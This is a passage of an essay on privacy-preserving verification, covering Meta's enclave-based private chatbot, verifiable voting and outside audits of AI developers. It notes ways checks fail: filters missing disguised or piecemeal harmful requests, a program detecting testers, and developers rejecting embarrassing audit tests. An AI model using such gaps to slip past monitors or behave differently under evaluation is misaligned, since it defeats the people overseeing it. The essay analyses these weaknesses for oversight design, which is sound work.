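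She also argues that companies are already building these services because customers will pay for privacy, so overseers could add their checks to existing equipment instead of forcing the industry to install something new.

Meta already does part of this. Christakis and Swire explain that it has trained its model to refuse some requests, and separate classifiers inside the enclave can also trigger a refusal. Meta's engineers don't see the question, the classifier's result or the refusal. They designed the system to hide how much data passes between the main program and the classifiers, because the amount might reveal the result. If a classifier flags Carla's messages as planning a murder, she gets a refusal, but nobody at Meta is alerted.

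Gloria Z is right, then, that a company can block a chatbot's answers without reading anyone's chats. But the filter covers only the enclave that contains it. An operator could run an unfiltered copy of the model on the same machine, which is a serious problem for any treaty that has to account for undeclared computation. Even for the declared copy, Carla and the inspector have to trust several things they can't see.

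### The chip makers' keys

Carla's phone accepts the report because it is signed with a key that AMD certified. A government that obtained AMD's certifying keys and Meta's cooperation could therefore run a server that kept every conversation, and phones would still receive a report naming the approved software.

Only a few companies hold keys of this kind. AMD, Intel and Nvidia, which supply most of the chips for these services, all have headquarters in Santa Clara, California, and answer to the same government. Gloria Z thinks parties to a treaty probably couldn't accept relying only on chip makers from one country. If private chatbots, domestic regulators and international inspectors all relied on the same few keys, a spy agency would also have far more reason to steal them, and a government more reason to demand them.

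Apple's first version required even more trust in one company. Apple made the chips, wrote the software and ran the servers, and the security firm Trail of Bits pointed out in *PCC* (2024) that it also "effectively owns the attestation keys", so Apple was vouching for itself. On Google's servers, Apple requires at least two independent manufacturers to vouch for any part that could leak customers' data. This protects better against a thief or a corrupt employee, who would have to compromise both manufacturers. It offers less protection against a government with authority over both, and Apple alone still decides which software its phones will accept.

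The enclave also has to keep out the machine's owner, but AMD doesn't promise to block every attack that uses patterns in a chip's activity. Meta (2025) acknowledged that people with physical access might defeat an enclave, and said it relied partly on ordinary security at its data centres. That is sensible protection against a burglar or a single bad employee, but it can't be relied on to stop Meta itself, which employs the guards. Under a treaty, the party being checked would be a state, with its own engineers and as much time alone with the chips as it wanted.

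Gloria Z concedes that unless outsiders can audit the whole system, it has "only shifted trust to the hardware vendors". To fix this, she would prefer chip makers to publish their designs, as the OpenTitan project has done for a security chip that some Chromebooks now use. But a published design doesn't show that the factory followed it, or that nobody copied the keys while putting them on the chips. Governments could send an inspector to the factory, but everyone else would then have to trust the inspector. She considers the origin of the keys the hardest part of the method to accept.

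### Gaps in the fingerprint

Even if chip makers are honest, a compromised server can pass the check, because a chip's report covers only what the chip has measured. Trail of Bits examined WhatsApp's system for Meta before the system launched and found 28 problems, eight of them serious. Several of the serious ones would have let a compromised server send a valid report to a user's phone.

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that the server loaded some settings after the chip had taken the fingerprint. It also accepted some information about its own hardware that the fingerprint didn't cover. A malicious insider could have used either gap to access people's messages. Phones also accepted the chip's report of how up to date its security was without checking it against AMD's certificate, and nothing in the report showed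 when the chip had made it. Meta fixed the missing time problem by adding the random number in Carla's request.

Before the launch, Meta fixed 16 of the problems completely and four partly. It left eight minor ones unfixed and published its reasons. A second firm, NCC Group, listed another 21 weaknesses in its own review, according to heise online's *Writing Help*. According to Christakis and Swire, NCC Group also pointed out that customers stay anonymous only if Meta and the relay company don't collude.

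Trail of Bits concluded that enclaves can support private AI, and that the faults were in Meta's implementation, not the basic idea. The audit is good evidence for that, since Meta was able to repair the serious faults. It is also evidence that a signed report means little until specialists have examined the system in detail. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) reports 12 weeks of effort, with Meta as the client. Meta releases a new version of the enclave's basic software about once a week. At that rate, it has replaced the software more than 60 times since the firm delivered its report in August 2025. A regulator who relied on enclaves would need continuous audits and would have to decide who employed the auditors.

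### From source code to server

The fingerprint identifies the machine instructions that the server runs, but people write and review programs as source code. To confirm that the two match, an outsider has to turn the source code into machine instructions and get exactly the same fingerprint, which works only if every tool and setting is identical. Trail of Bits found that Meta had made progress towards this but that complete reproducibility was still difficult. Meta also releases its programs only to "eligible researchers".

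Apple promises to publish every program its servers run, but only some of the source code, so researchers may have to work out what a program does from its machine instructions. Apple can also take up to 90 days to publish a program after entering it in the log, and during that time iPhones may trust software that no outsider has examined.

The log needs checking too. Apple's is a true transparency log, but a footnote in Meta's guide calls Cloudflare's "a simple log maintained by a third party", so its users have to trust Cloudflare. In May 2026 a security firm called Secorizon examined 40 sections of the log and reported that 30 had never moved past their starting point and that nobody had set up the other 10. As TechRepublic noted, this didn't show that Meta could read anyone's chats, but it did raise doubts about whether outsiders could use the log to check anything at the time.

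### What counts as misuse

If engineers solved all these problems, Carla would know exactly which filter had checked her question, but the filter would still apply whatever definition of misuse its makers had chosen.

At the launch of Incognito Chat, Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, said the AI would refuse questions that people could interpret as harmful or illegal (MacRumors, 2026). Carla's question fits that description, although a carer has good reason to ask it. In some countries, a question about where to get an abortion fits it too.

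Meta lets researchers inspect its programs but keeps its AI models and their standing instructions private, so the public log contains only their fingerprints. Classifiers are also AI models. If Meta treats them like its other models, people can confirm that everyone gets the same filter but can't examine what it blocks. A new version would appear in the log only as another fingerprint, so outsiders couldn't tell if it also blocked questions about a planned strike, just as they couldn't have told if Apple's list of banned photos included a political poster.

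A filter that refuses is still easier to check than a secret list of photos, because people can see its refusals. A journalist could ask a thousand questions about the strike and count how many are refused. Meta couldn't give her a more lenient filter than everyone else, because the relay hides who is asking. Researchers could also inspect the program around the filter to see whether its verdicts ever leave the enclave. Ordinary chatbots don't allow either of these checks.

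The journalist's test would fail if the filter answered normally and secretly reported the users. Researchers might find the part of the program that sent the reports, but if the classifier was private, they still couldn't tell what triggered a report. The public can therefore supervise a filter much better if it refuses requests than if it secretly reports users.

Filters also make mistakes. Christakis and Swire note that filters miss ambiguous requests, new tricks, and harmful purposes that people disguise as fiction or reveal gradually. Enclaves make these mistakes harder to correct, because the company can't study real conversations to see what its filter missed. If the enclave deletes every conversation, its filter also can't detect that someone has asked for one part of a dangerous recipe each day for a month. Designers could have the enclave keep a history of each customer, but that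 would create the long personal record that people use a private service to avoid.

### What happens to Carla

Christakis and Swire describe how companies usually check ordinary chatbot conversations for misuse. Software flags some conversations, human reviewers at the company read some of those, and the company refers the most serious cases to the police. OpenAI can keep even temporary chats for up to 30 days to look for misuse.

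Companies are under pressure to report more of these cases. In April 2026, plaintiffs sued OpenAI for wrongful death over an attack in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, because the company had not referred the case to the police beforehand. The suits depend on what the company knew or should have known. Christakis and Swire observe that this creates a perverse incentive, since companies that watch more carefully for danger collect more evidence against themselves.

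Incognito Chat removes most of that evidence. If the filter flags Carla, she gets a refusal, or perhaps a helpline number. Nobody opens a case, so she has no verdict to appeal, though she can report the conversation to Meta for review. This is tolerable for her because she loses only an answer and can ask a pharmacist instead. But if she really were planning a murder, nobody would be warned. Christakis and Swire sum up the legal effect as "no knowledge, no liability". They argue that courts and regulators would have to hold Meta responsible for how it designed the filter, since nobody could show that it knew about a particular conversation.

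South (2025), in *Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems*, distinguishes verifiability from auditability. Verifiability means being able to confirm a claim about a system, such as that it deletes chats. Auditability includes being able to trace what happened when someone is harmed. South argues that the right technology can provide both along with privacy. Incognito Chat offers verifiability but gives up much of auditability by deleting everything.

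Gloria Z's proposal would go further than a refusal, because a second AI system would decide what to do about flagged conversations. She doesn't say what that system could do to a customer, whether it would tell them, or how they could appeal. If a service handled 100 million conversations a day and the two systems together wrongly flagged one in a million, they would flag 100 innocent people every day. If a person then reads those conversations, the service can promise only that nobody reads a chat unless software has flagged it as possibly dangerous. If no person reads them, Carla could lose her account or get a visit from the police because of a software decision that nobody has checked.

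Punishing or reporting her would also require her name, which the present design is built to hide. Designers could attach a sealed copy of each customer's identity to the request and split the key between the company and a judge, much as the agencies in the tower search split theirs. The judge could then refuse to identify someone who had only asked one question about insulin. But the design would contain a way to identify every customer, and its safety would depend on who appointed the judge.

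To appeal, Carla would need to know that the filter had flagged her and have a record of what she wrote, which Incognito Chat deletes by default. Meta has said its app will let people see a log of their requests to Private Processing. An enclave could add a signed note identifying the filter that flagged a conversation, so that an independent reviewer could run the same filter on the same words. The reviewer would need to see Carla's chat, but she could choose whether to share it. Police would object to warning real suspects, so the law might have to allow delayed notice, as Scheffler and colleagues proposed for people whose photos a company had opened by mistake.

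Private companies have little reason to build this for their customers unless a law requires it, and customers have little say in what companies build instead. On 8 May 2026, five days before it announced Incognito Chat, Meta stopped offering end-to-end encryption for private messages on Instagram, saying that very few people had used it. A company could likewise add a reporting channel to its enclave by publishing a new version of the software. Researchers who inspected the program might notice, but customers who objected could only stop using the service.

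## Voting systems: checks that citizens can make themselves

Citizens who distrust a vote count can't opt out of the government it produces, the way customers can stop using a private chatbot whose filter they distrust. Elections also pose an old version of the problem that privacy-preserving verification is meant to solve. Nobody should be able to learn how a particular person voted, yet everybody, including the losers, needs good reason to believe the total. Judges and cryptographers have both worked out detailed answers, and they disagree about whether checking by experts is enough.

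### Germany's voting computers

In the German parliamentary election of 2005, about two million people in five states voted on computers made by the Dutch company Nedap. Voters pressed keys on a panel laid out like a ballot paper, and the machine stored each vote in its memory and displayed the totals at the end of the day. The national measurement institute had tested sample machines and the interior ministry had approved them. The ministry refused to publish the test reports, citing Nedap's company secrets.

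Two citizens challenged the election. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* (2009) held that using these machines had been unconstitutional, but let the election result stand. Under the court's test, a citizen must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting "reliably and without special expert knowledge".

The judges based the test on three principles in the German constitution. In a democracy, every office-holder's authority goes back to an election, so a hidden fault in the election would undermine that authority. In a republic, elections are the joint concern of all citizens, so monitoring them is also the citizens' job. The rule of law requires that people can see what state bodies do. The judges also worried that one change to a program could alter the votes on every machine that runs it, whereas rigging a paper count takes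 a lot of effort and carries a high risk of discovery.

Nedap's machines failed the test because voters could see that the machine had registered a vote but not what it had stored. Officials could compare the number of votes with the number of voters and have the machine read its memory again. If someone had programmed the machines to move one vote in 20 from one party to another, neither check would have detected it.

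The interior ministry argued that its technical and organisational safeguards ruled out tampering as effectively as a paper election does. The judges replied that official tests, seals and criminal penalties couldn't make up for citizens' inability to check for themselves. Only specialists can assess a technical test, and the test takes place long before anyone votes. For the same reasons, they thought publishing the source code would add little.

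The judges also denied that secrecy and public checking conflict. A voter marks a paper slip alone, and every later step can take place in public. They would allow exceptions to public checking that serve other constitutional interests, as postal voting does by letting more people take part, but not exceptions made just to get results faster.

The judgment doesn't ban voting computers. A machine could print each vote for the voter to check and keep the paper for a recount, or a scanner could count ballots that voters had marked by hand. The judges left open whether any other technical method could meet the court's requirements.

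### Dina's encrypted ballot

Cryptographers have developed end-to-end verifiable voting, which lets a voter check that the system recorded her vote correctly and lets anyone check the total, without revealing individual votes.

Suppose three people vote on whether to build a bridge. As in the earlier examples, all the calculations keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. The election has a public base number, 2, and a public key, 8. A yes vote counts as 1 and a no vote as 0. For each vote v, the voting device picks a random number r and encrypts the vote as a pair of numbers:

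(2^r, 2^v × 8^r) mod 23.

| Voter | Vote | Random number | Encrypted ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | Yes | 2 | 4, 13 |
| Emil | No | 5 | 9, 16 |
| Farah | Yes | 3 | 8, 12 |

The voting device gives a voter a receipt with a fingerprint of her encrypted ballot. Officials post all the encrypted ballots on a public board, where she can check that hers is there and unchanged. The receipt doesn't show how she voted, so a vote-buyer or a bullying employer can't use it to find out.

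The receipt also doesn't show whether the device encrypted the vote Dina chose. To find out, she can challenge the device after it produces the encrypted ballot but before she casts it. The device then has to reveal its random number so that she, or software she trusts, can redo the calculation. If a tampered device had encrypted a no vote with the random number 2, the ballot would be 4, 18. No random number turns a yes vote into that pair, so Dina would know the device had changed her vote. The challenge makes the ballot readable, so she discards it and makes a new one. Tampered software must produce each ballot before the voter enters her choice to cast or challenge it, so it risks exposure every time it alters one.

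Nobody decrypts the individual ballots to count them. Officials multiply the first numbers of the three pairs together, which leaves 12, and then the second numbers, which also leaves 12. Three trustees hold secret exponents, here 4, 2 and 8. Each raises the first 12 to their own exponent, which leaves 13, 6 and 8. Multiplying these results together leaves 3. The second 12 divided by 3 is 4, which is 2², so there were two yes votes. If any trustee is missing, the others can't work out the 3.

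Zero-knowledge proofs show that the trustees used the right exponents and that every ballot contains a 0 or a 1, so nobody can slip in 100 votes at once. Anyone can download the board and repeat the count. Observers still need to compare the ballots with the list of people who voted, because officials could otherwise add ballots for people who stayed at home.

This is much better than what German voters had in 2005, because outsiders can check the real votes after the election instead of relying on a test of a sample machine. It would still probably fail the German test if it replaced paper, because Dina can look for her receipt without training but has to rely on software and people who understand the proofs to check a challenge or the total.

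### Three hundred checks

Not everybody has to check. Suppose tampered devices alter a share p of all ballots, and voters check k ballots chosen at random. Each check misses the fraud with probability 1 − p, so the chance that at least one check catches it is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If the devices alter 1 per cent of ballots, 100 checks have a 63 per cent chance of detecting the fraud and 300 checks have a 95 per cent chance. Those 300 checks work about as well for 50 million voters as for 50,000. If the devices alter only 0.1 per cent of ballots, which could still change the winner of a very close race, 300 checks have a 26 per cent chance and it takes about 3,000 to reach 95 per cent.

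The formula suggests that a few careful people can protect everyone else. But it assumes that the software can't predict who will check, and that whoever checks an altered ballot notices the change and reports it.

### What voters notice

Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues tested the second assumption in *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, using a much easier check than a cryptographic challenge. A ballot-marking device is a computer that prints the voter's choices on paper for the voter to read before a scanner counts them. This arrangement is close to what the German judges had said would be acceptable.

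In 2019 the researchers, most of them from the University of Michigan, set up mock polling places in two public libraries in Ann Arbor. They recruited 241 people, told them the study was about how easy a new machine was to use, and gave them a ballot with 13 races from the city's latest election. The machines changed the vote in one race on every printout. An observer noted who looked at the paper for at least two seconds.

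| Prompt | People | Looked at the printout | Told a poll worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 40% | 7% |
| Sign above the scanner | 30 | 13% | 7% |
| Reminder before voting | 30 | 47% | 7% |
| Statement after printing that the paper is the official record | 25 | 92% | 16% |
| Question after printing about whether they had reviewed every choice | 31 | 39% | 13% |
| List of candidates to vote for, and the statement | 13 | 100% | 38% |
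| List of candidates to vote for, and the question | 21 | 95% | 86% |

Some of the groups are very small, and people may take more care in a real election. However, Appel's *Why voters should mark ballots by hand* reports similar behaviour from a study of a real polling place, where half the voters didn't inspect their printouts and the rest spent an average of 3.9 seconds on 18 contests.

Voters can make the check. People required to compare their printouts with a list made only four errors in 1,440 contests (Kortum, 2022, *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*). Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020) had already concluded in *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question* that most voters can verify their ballots but don't. The large effect of a list and a well-timed question in Ann Arbor also suggests that officials could help a lot.

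Low reporting rates greatly weaken spot checks. If machines alter 1 per cent of ballots and only 6.6 per cent of the affected voters tell anyone, the chance of at least one complaint from 300 voters is 18 per cent, compared with 95 per cent if all of them did. In a national election somebody would certainly complain, but poll workers would have to recognise the complaint as a sign of fraud. Bernhard and colleagues consider a race with a 1 per cent margin and 1,000 voters at each polling place. If voters corrected 80 per cent of the altered ballots, an attacker who changed just enough votes to win would cause about 20 complaints at each place. At the 6.6 per cent rate, the same calculation gives about one complaint for every three places.

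A poll worker who heard only one complaint all day would probably assume the voter had pressed the wrong button. Five of the 44 participants who reported a change thought they might have made the mistake themselves. Encrypted voting has an advantage here because a voter who plans to challenge a ballot can have a witness watch which button she presses. She will discard that ballot, so she doesn't need to keep it secret.

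Officials could also do the testing. Wallach (2019), in *On the security of ballot marking devices*, looks for auditing procedures that would give election administrators confidence in their machines, so that voters could keep a device that many disabled people find easier to use. Official testers know what they entered and have a reason to read the printout. But Bernhard and colleagues cite an argument that testing can't rule out this kind of fraud, and a fraudulent program might detect testers from the way they use the screen. Official testing also means that the state does the checking, which the German judges refused to accept as a substitute for checks by citizens.

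In the Ann Arbor experiment, 12 participants wrote that they found the paper trail reassuring or would be comfortable voting only on paper, but only three of them had noticed that their own printout was wrong. The numbers are tiny, but the other nine took comfort from a safeguard that works only if voters read the printout. Privacy guarantees have a similar problem. *SoK* (Hicks, 2023), a survey of technologies for making computer systems more transparent, cites research in which people's judgement and misdirection could make privacy labels, which summarise what an app does with personal data, ineffective. It adds that developers who write the labels often lack the expertise to get them right, and that companies may use labels as cover. A message on a phone that it has "verified" a private AI server could also reassure people, whether or not anyone has examined the software.

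### The cryptographers' lost key

Members of the International Association for Cryptologic Research understand encrypted voting as well as anyone. In October and November 2025 they used Helios, an open-source system for end-to-end verifiable voting, to elect three directors and four officers. Three trustees each held a share of the key, and all three shares were needed to decrypt the result. After voting closed, two trustees supplied their shares, but the third, Moti Yung, had lost his, so the result could not be decrypted.

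*Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* (Turner, 2025) quotes the association as saying it was "technically impossible" to obtain the result. The association cancelled the election and held a new one from 21 November to 20 December. Yung resigned as a trustee. For the new election, the association gave the trustees written procedures for looking after their keys, and any two of the three could now decrypt the result.

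The original rule ensured that no two trustees could together read individual votes. heise online's *WTF* points out that the cryptographers had treated such a plot as a greater danger than locking themselves out. The new rule slightly weakens security, because two dishonest trustees are now enough to read the votes. Suppose each trustee independently has a 2 per cent chance of losing their key and a 2 per cent chance of being corrupt. Under the old rule, a lost key makes about one election in 17 fail, while all three trustees are corrupt in only one in 125,000. Under the new rule, at least two trustees lose their keys in about one election in 845, and at least two are corrupt equally often. The new rule is better on these figures, but a society that expected its government to pressure the trustees might reasonably prefer the old one. Designers face the same choice when they split the keys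 that can switch off AI chips.

The verification worked throughout, although members could confirm only that they had no result. Anyone could see on the public election page which trustee's share was missing, so nobody had to take the association's word for what had gone wrong.

The association could vote again, which is much harder for a state. In March 2026 the Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt couldn't decrypt 2,048 electronic votes in a national referendum, most of them from citizens abroad. Swissinfo's *E-voting debacle in Basel* (2026) reports that officials tried three USB sticks holding the correct code, but none worked. One voter who asked to vote another way learned that it was too late. The votes wouldn't have changed the outcome, but the Federal Chancellery acknowledged that failing to count them violated the voters' political rights. The canton then suspended electronic voting until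 the end of the year, according to a written question in its parliament (Grosser Rat Basel-Stadt, *Schriftliche Anfrage betreffend Teilnahme-Möglichkeiten von Auslandschweizerinnen und -Schweizern*, 2026).

### Rival experts or ordinary citizens

Those who favor leaving the checking to experts can point out that hardly anyone watches a paper count either. Most voters rely on their party's observers and assume that someone would raise the alarm if the count were dishonest. On this view, citizens don't need to understand zero-knowledge proofs as long as anyone who does is free to examine them, including experts eager to find a fault. The spot-check formula supports this argument, because a few hundred careful checkers can protect an election better than millions of voters who glance at a printout for four seconds.

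The German judges held that citizens must be able to check for themselves, even if few ever do. This ability becomes important when experts disagree. A sceptical voter who hears conflicting accounts of a paper count from two parties' observers can go to the recount and watch people sort slips into piles. But if two cryptographers disagree about a proof, she can only decide which of them to believe, and she will probably believe the one who shares her politics. There are also far fewer cryptographers than people who can count, so a government could more easily hire or frighten most of them.

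For elections, the judges have the better argument, because paper ballots are cheap and work well. Officials can also run an encrypted count alongside the paper one. AI oversight has no equivalent of the paper ballot. Nobody can tell from a model's weights whether it would help someone make a weapon, and a jury of ordinary citizens couldn't find out without expert help. Accepting only checks that lay people can make would therefore exclude almost all technical oversight of AI, including the kinds that limit a government's power. The public has to delegate much of this checking, but AI oversight mostly fails to meet the conditions for delegation that elections largely meet.

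Experts must be able to check a system without asking permission from the people they are checking. Hicks gives the example of Horizon, the British Post Office accounting software behind one of the country's worst miscarriages of justice. Operators of such systems can obstruct people who challenge the results by controlling information, such as lists of known errors. In AI oversight, experts can check independently only what companies release. Anyone can test a public chatbot, but Meta chooses who may inspect its private AI service.

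The checkers also need to be rivals. Universities, campaign groups and competing companies have reasons to look for faults in AI systems, and sometimes find them. But the most thorough examination of Meta's service came from a firm Meta had hired. Transparency logs can at least help rivals confirm that they are all examining the same software.

Finally, a failed check must have consequences. Hicks cites research on English local authorities, where the government replaced formal audits with a duty to publish data. This weakened accountability because citizens lacked the time and resources to do the auditors' work. Publication worked better in countries where the official auditors were corrupt, because it gave people a way to bypass them. Hicks gives Certificate Transparency, which records the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, as an example of a public log that works.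 Google runs the dominant browser, so it has a reason to keep the system going and the power to insist that certificates appear in the logs. Few other systems have such a backer, and this arrangement gives one company a lot of power.

A losing candidate can take evidence of a miscount to court and may get a recount or a new election. Someone wrongly flagged by an AI filter often has no record to show a court. When outside experts find a fault in a private AI service, the company usually decides what to do about it.

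Some parts of AI oversight don't require expertise. Anybody can understand who holds the keys, who appointed the keyholders, how many people a filter flagged last year and how many of those turned out to be innocent. A legislature could require overseers to publish these facts and let local journalists or opposition parties inspect the records behind them, as they can now watch votes being counted.

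## Outside audits of AI developers: who picks the auditor and the question

When the public leaves the checking of AI to experts, AI developers usually choose the experts and decide what they may ask. Developers have a legitimate reason to be selective, because an outsider who examines an unreleased model may learn secrets that a rival would pay for. OpenMined, a nonprofit that Andrew Trask founded in 2017, has spent years building software that would let outsiders examine a model without learning those secrets.

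### Testing what the tester can't see

OpenMined's software, PySyft, lets a researcher analyze data that stays with its owner. The owner loads the real data onto a secure server and gives the researcher invented data in the same format. The researcher writes a program that works on the invented data, then submits the program to the owner. If the owner approves it, the program runs on the real data, and the researcher receives only the result.

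*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a 2023 pilot in which outside researchers studied the recommendation algorithm of the French video site Dailymotion. The pilot came from the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments, companies and campaign groups formed after the 2019 terrorist shootings in New Zealand. Dailymotion supplied a table linking each video's title and tags to how strongly its algorithm recommended the video. Because the researchers never saw the table, the two sides avoided the long legal review that such projects usually need.

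A trial in 2024 was harder because both sides had information to protect. The UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, wanted to keep its biology questions from Anthropic, and Anthropic wanted to keep its model's weights from the institute. They put the questions and the weights into a secure enclave, which would run only a program that both organizations had read and signed.

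*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Google DeepMind let two outside evaluators, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, test one of its Gemini models in a similar way. According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, OpenAI's former policy chief, Miles Brundage, formed AVERI to set standards for AI audits.

| Pilot | Who proposed the question | Who approved it | What left the system | What the public learned |
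|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dailymotion, 2023 | Outside researchers | Dailymotion | The answer to the approved question | The algorithm didn't disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos |
| Anthropic, 2024 | The UK institute, which supplied the test program | Anthropic and the institute | The results, which went only to the researcher who started the test | How the procedure worked and how long it took |
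| Google, 2026 | AVERI and the Singapore institute | The parties, through PySyft | The results, but not the weights; Google saw neither the questions nor the model's responses | How the procedure worked, with the findings in a separate technical report |

The 2024 trial used GPT-2, a public model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's secret model, and five rows of a public dataset in place of the institute's secret questions. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the main result as "a baseline in operational and procedural performance". They add that larger groups of chips could leak secrets through the timing of their messages, and that the institute's researcher could see the model's full design. In OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the organisers concede that the trial "did not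 accomplish the central milestone" of protecting actual secrets on both sides.

The Google pilot did accomplish it, though with a small model about a year old. The pilot also ran in Google's own cloud, so the evaluators relied on an enclave in Google's data centre to keep their questions from Google. OpenMined lists Google among its early funders. Another OpenMined project let outsiders test private training data held by the research group EleutherAI. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* reports that this project "primarily focused on the evaluation method rather than on the particular outcome".

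These trials are small, but they considerably weaken the developers' excuse. Beers and Toner conclude that companies can no longer treat privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive reasons to refuse researchers access.

### The right to refuse

Companies can still refuse researchers without giving a reason. Beers and Toner note that in every deployment so far, owners have had "the right to approve or deny all research questions".

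Someone needs to read the programs before they run, because a researcher could submit a "test" that copied out the model's weights, and the enclave would run it like any other program. But a company that may refuse a program because it leaks secrets can also refuse one because the result would be embarrassing. Suppose researchers propose ten tests, and the company knows from its own work that the model would fail three of them. If it refuses those three and approves the rest, the public sees seven passes, all with genuine certificates.

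Publishing the refusals would help. In the 2024 trial, both organisations received a log of every action in the project. If outsiders could read such a log, a journalist could ask the company why it had refused three tests, and a regulator could ask an independent engineer whether those tests would have leaked anything.

In Dailymotion's pilot, the company also chose and uploaded the data, so the researchers had no proof that the table was complete. Beers and Toner say future versions could prevent what Bluemke and colleagues call the edit problem, in which an owner deletes records or swaps the audited model for another.

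The 2024 trial took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. The computers needed only 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent most of the rest agreeing on what to run. Trask and colleagues want future research to avoid this delay. Approving a list of tests in advance would avoid it and make frequent audits much easier, but whoever wrote the list would then decide what auditors could ask. Participants also wanted something like a web browser's padlock icon to show that a result was sound. Such an icon could give people false comfort, like the paper trail that voters hadn't read.

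Outside assessors sometimes review a developer's tests instead of running their own. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, it retrained them to see how dangerous a malicious user could make them. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* explains that this took so many resources that the company asked outside assessors to review its methods and results instead of repeating the work. That was a sensible use of scarce experts, but they were judging evidence that OpenAI had produced.

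### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

An auditor who is free to ask any question may still prefer not to ask some of them. The best evidence on this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where many polluting plants had to get a yearly environmental audit from a private firm that the plant chose and paid. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of a different arrangement, which the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator.

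Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The existing audit system stayed in place at 240 of them. At the other 233, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. In the second year, these auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. Engineers from independent colleges repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of the plants.

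Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant falsely. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the worst polluters cleaned up. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully where the plant hadn't hired them, so the old system's problem wasn't simply that it attracted dishonest people.

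A little arithmetic shows why the rules mattered. Let V be the future business an auditor keeps by giving a false pass, b the chance that a repeat check exposes it, and L what the auditor then loses. A false pass is profitable if

V > b × L.

Suppose an AI developer's contract earns its auditor $5 million a year in profit and would last another four years, so V is $20 million. If one false pass in 100 comes to light, honesty pays better only if the auditor stands to lose more than $2 billion when caught. If repeat checks catch one in five, that threshold falls to $100 million. Assigning auditors at random reduces V to almost nothing, because a false pass no longer helps the auditor keep the client.

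Duflo and colleagues changed the assignment, the pay and the checks together, so their experiment didn't measure the effect of each change separately. AI evaluators also differ from Gujarat's audit firms. There are few of them, many are researchers who care about their scientific reputations, and journalists follow their work. But they have even fewer potential clients, so losing one would hurt more. An engineer can also repeat a smoke reading, whereas there is no agreed way to measure whether a model could help someone make a weapon, so an AI auditor could favor a client without reporting a false number.

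### What a certificate leaves out

An enclave would have stopped the Gujarat auditors' simplest trick, which was to report a figure just under the limit whatever the chimney was emitting. In an AI audit, the enclave's certificate can tie together the model M, the test program T, the questions Q and the result y:

y = T(M, Q).

Anyone who trusts the chip can be confident that y is what this test gives on this model. But a tough auditor and one eager to please the developer would get the same y and equally valid certificates if they submitted the same easy questions. The auditor's independence depends on why they chose T and Q, who paid them and whom they hope to work for next year. None of this is part of the calculation, so no proof about the calculation can reveal it. For example, an auditor eager to please the developer could set the test program to stop the model after ten minutes, when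 a model that can't plan a cyberattack in that time might manage it in ten hours.

The same is true of proofs that don't require giving an auditor access, since someone still has to choose the statement to prove.

Cryptography can protect an auditor who is already independent. *Position* (2025), a paper on outside evaluation of private AI systems, argues that people can't fully trust evaluators' independence or results if the evaluators lack privacy. A developer that can't see the questions, as in the Google pilot, is less able to work out what an auditor is investigating and apply pressure before the results arrive.

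Cryptography could also make random assignment hard to rig. Suppose ten approved auditors are numbered from 0 to 9. The developer, the regulator and a consumer group each pick a digit and publish a cryptographic commitment to it. They then reveal the digits, say 7, 4 and 8, which add up to 19, and the last digit of the total selects auditor 9. As long as one of the three picked at random, the other two can't control the result. The rules would need a penalty for anyone who refused to reveal their digit after seeing the others, and a fair way to choose the ten auditors, because a random draw wouldn't help if all ten favored the developer.

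### Evaluators with a desk in the building

In the autumn of 2026, several AI companies began to favour a different kind of audit, in which outsiders work inside the company and see almost everything. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company has started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments.

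An evaluator who works inside the company can notice things that nobody thought to ask about. They might overhear that a safety test was cut short and ask why, whereas a researcher using PySyft learns only the answer to one approved question. But the evaluator also learns the company's secrets, so the company will admit only a few people it trusts. Hundreds of researchers could in principle use PySyft, including some the company dislikes. The public would probably be better off with both kinds of access, since the inside evaluators could suggest questions for the PySyft researchers to test.

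Embedded evaluators are also easier to capture, because they depend on the company for access and see its staff every day. More than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter meant to guard against this. They ask each company to use evaluators that it doesn't own or govern and that have no other significant business with it. They also ask that evaluators control what they write and take no payment that depends on their findings.

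The last condition is weaker than it sounds, because Gujarat's plants didn't need to offer a bonus to get a clean report. Auditors knew the plants would be hiring again the next year. The Gujarat reform went further than the letter does, since plants no longer chose or paid their auditors.

On the day the letter appeared, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would also evaluate its models. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company is expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it benefits when they trust AI products. Anthropic acknowledges that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation" and that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

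### The White House pact

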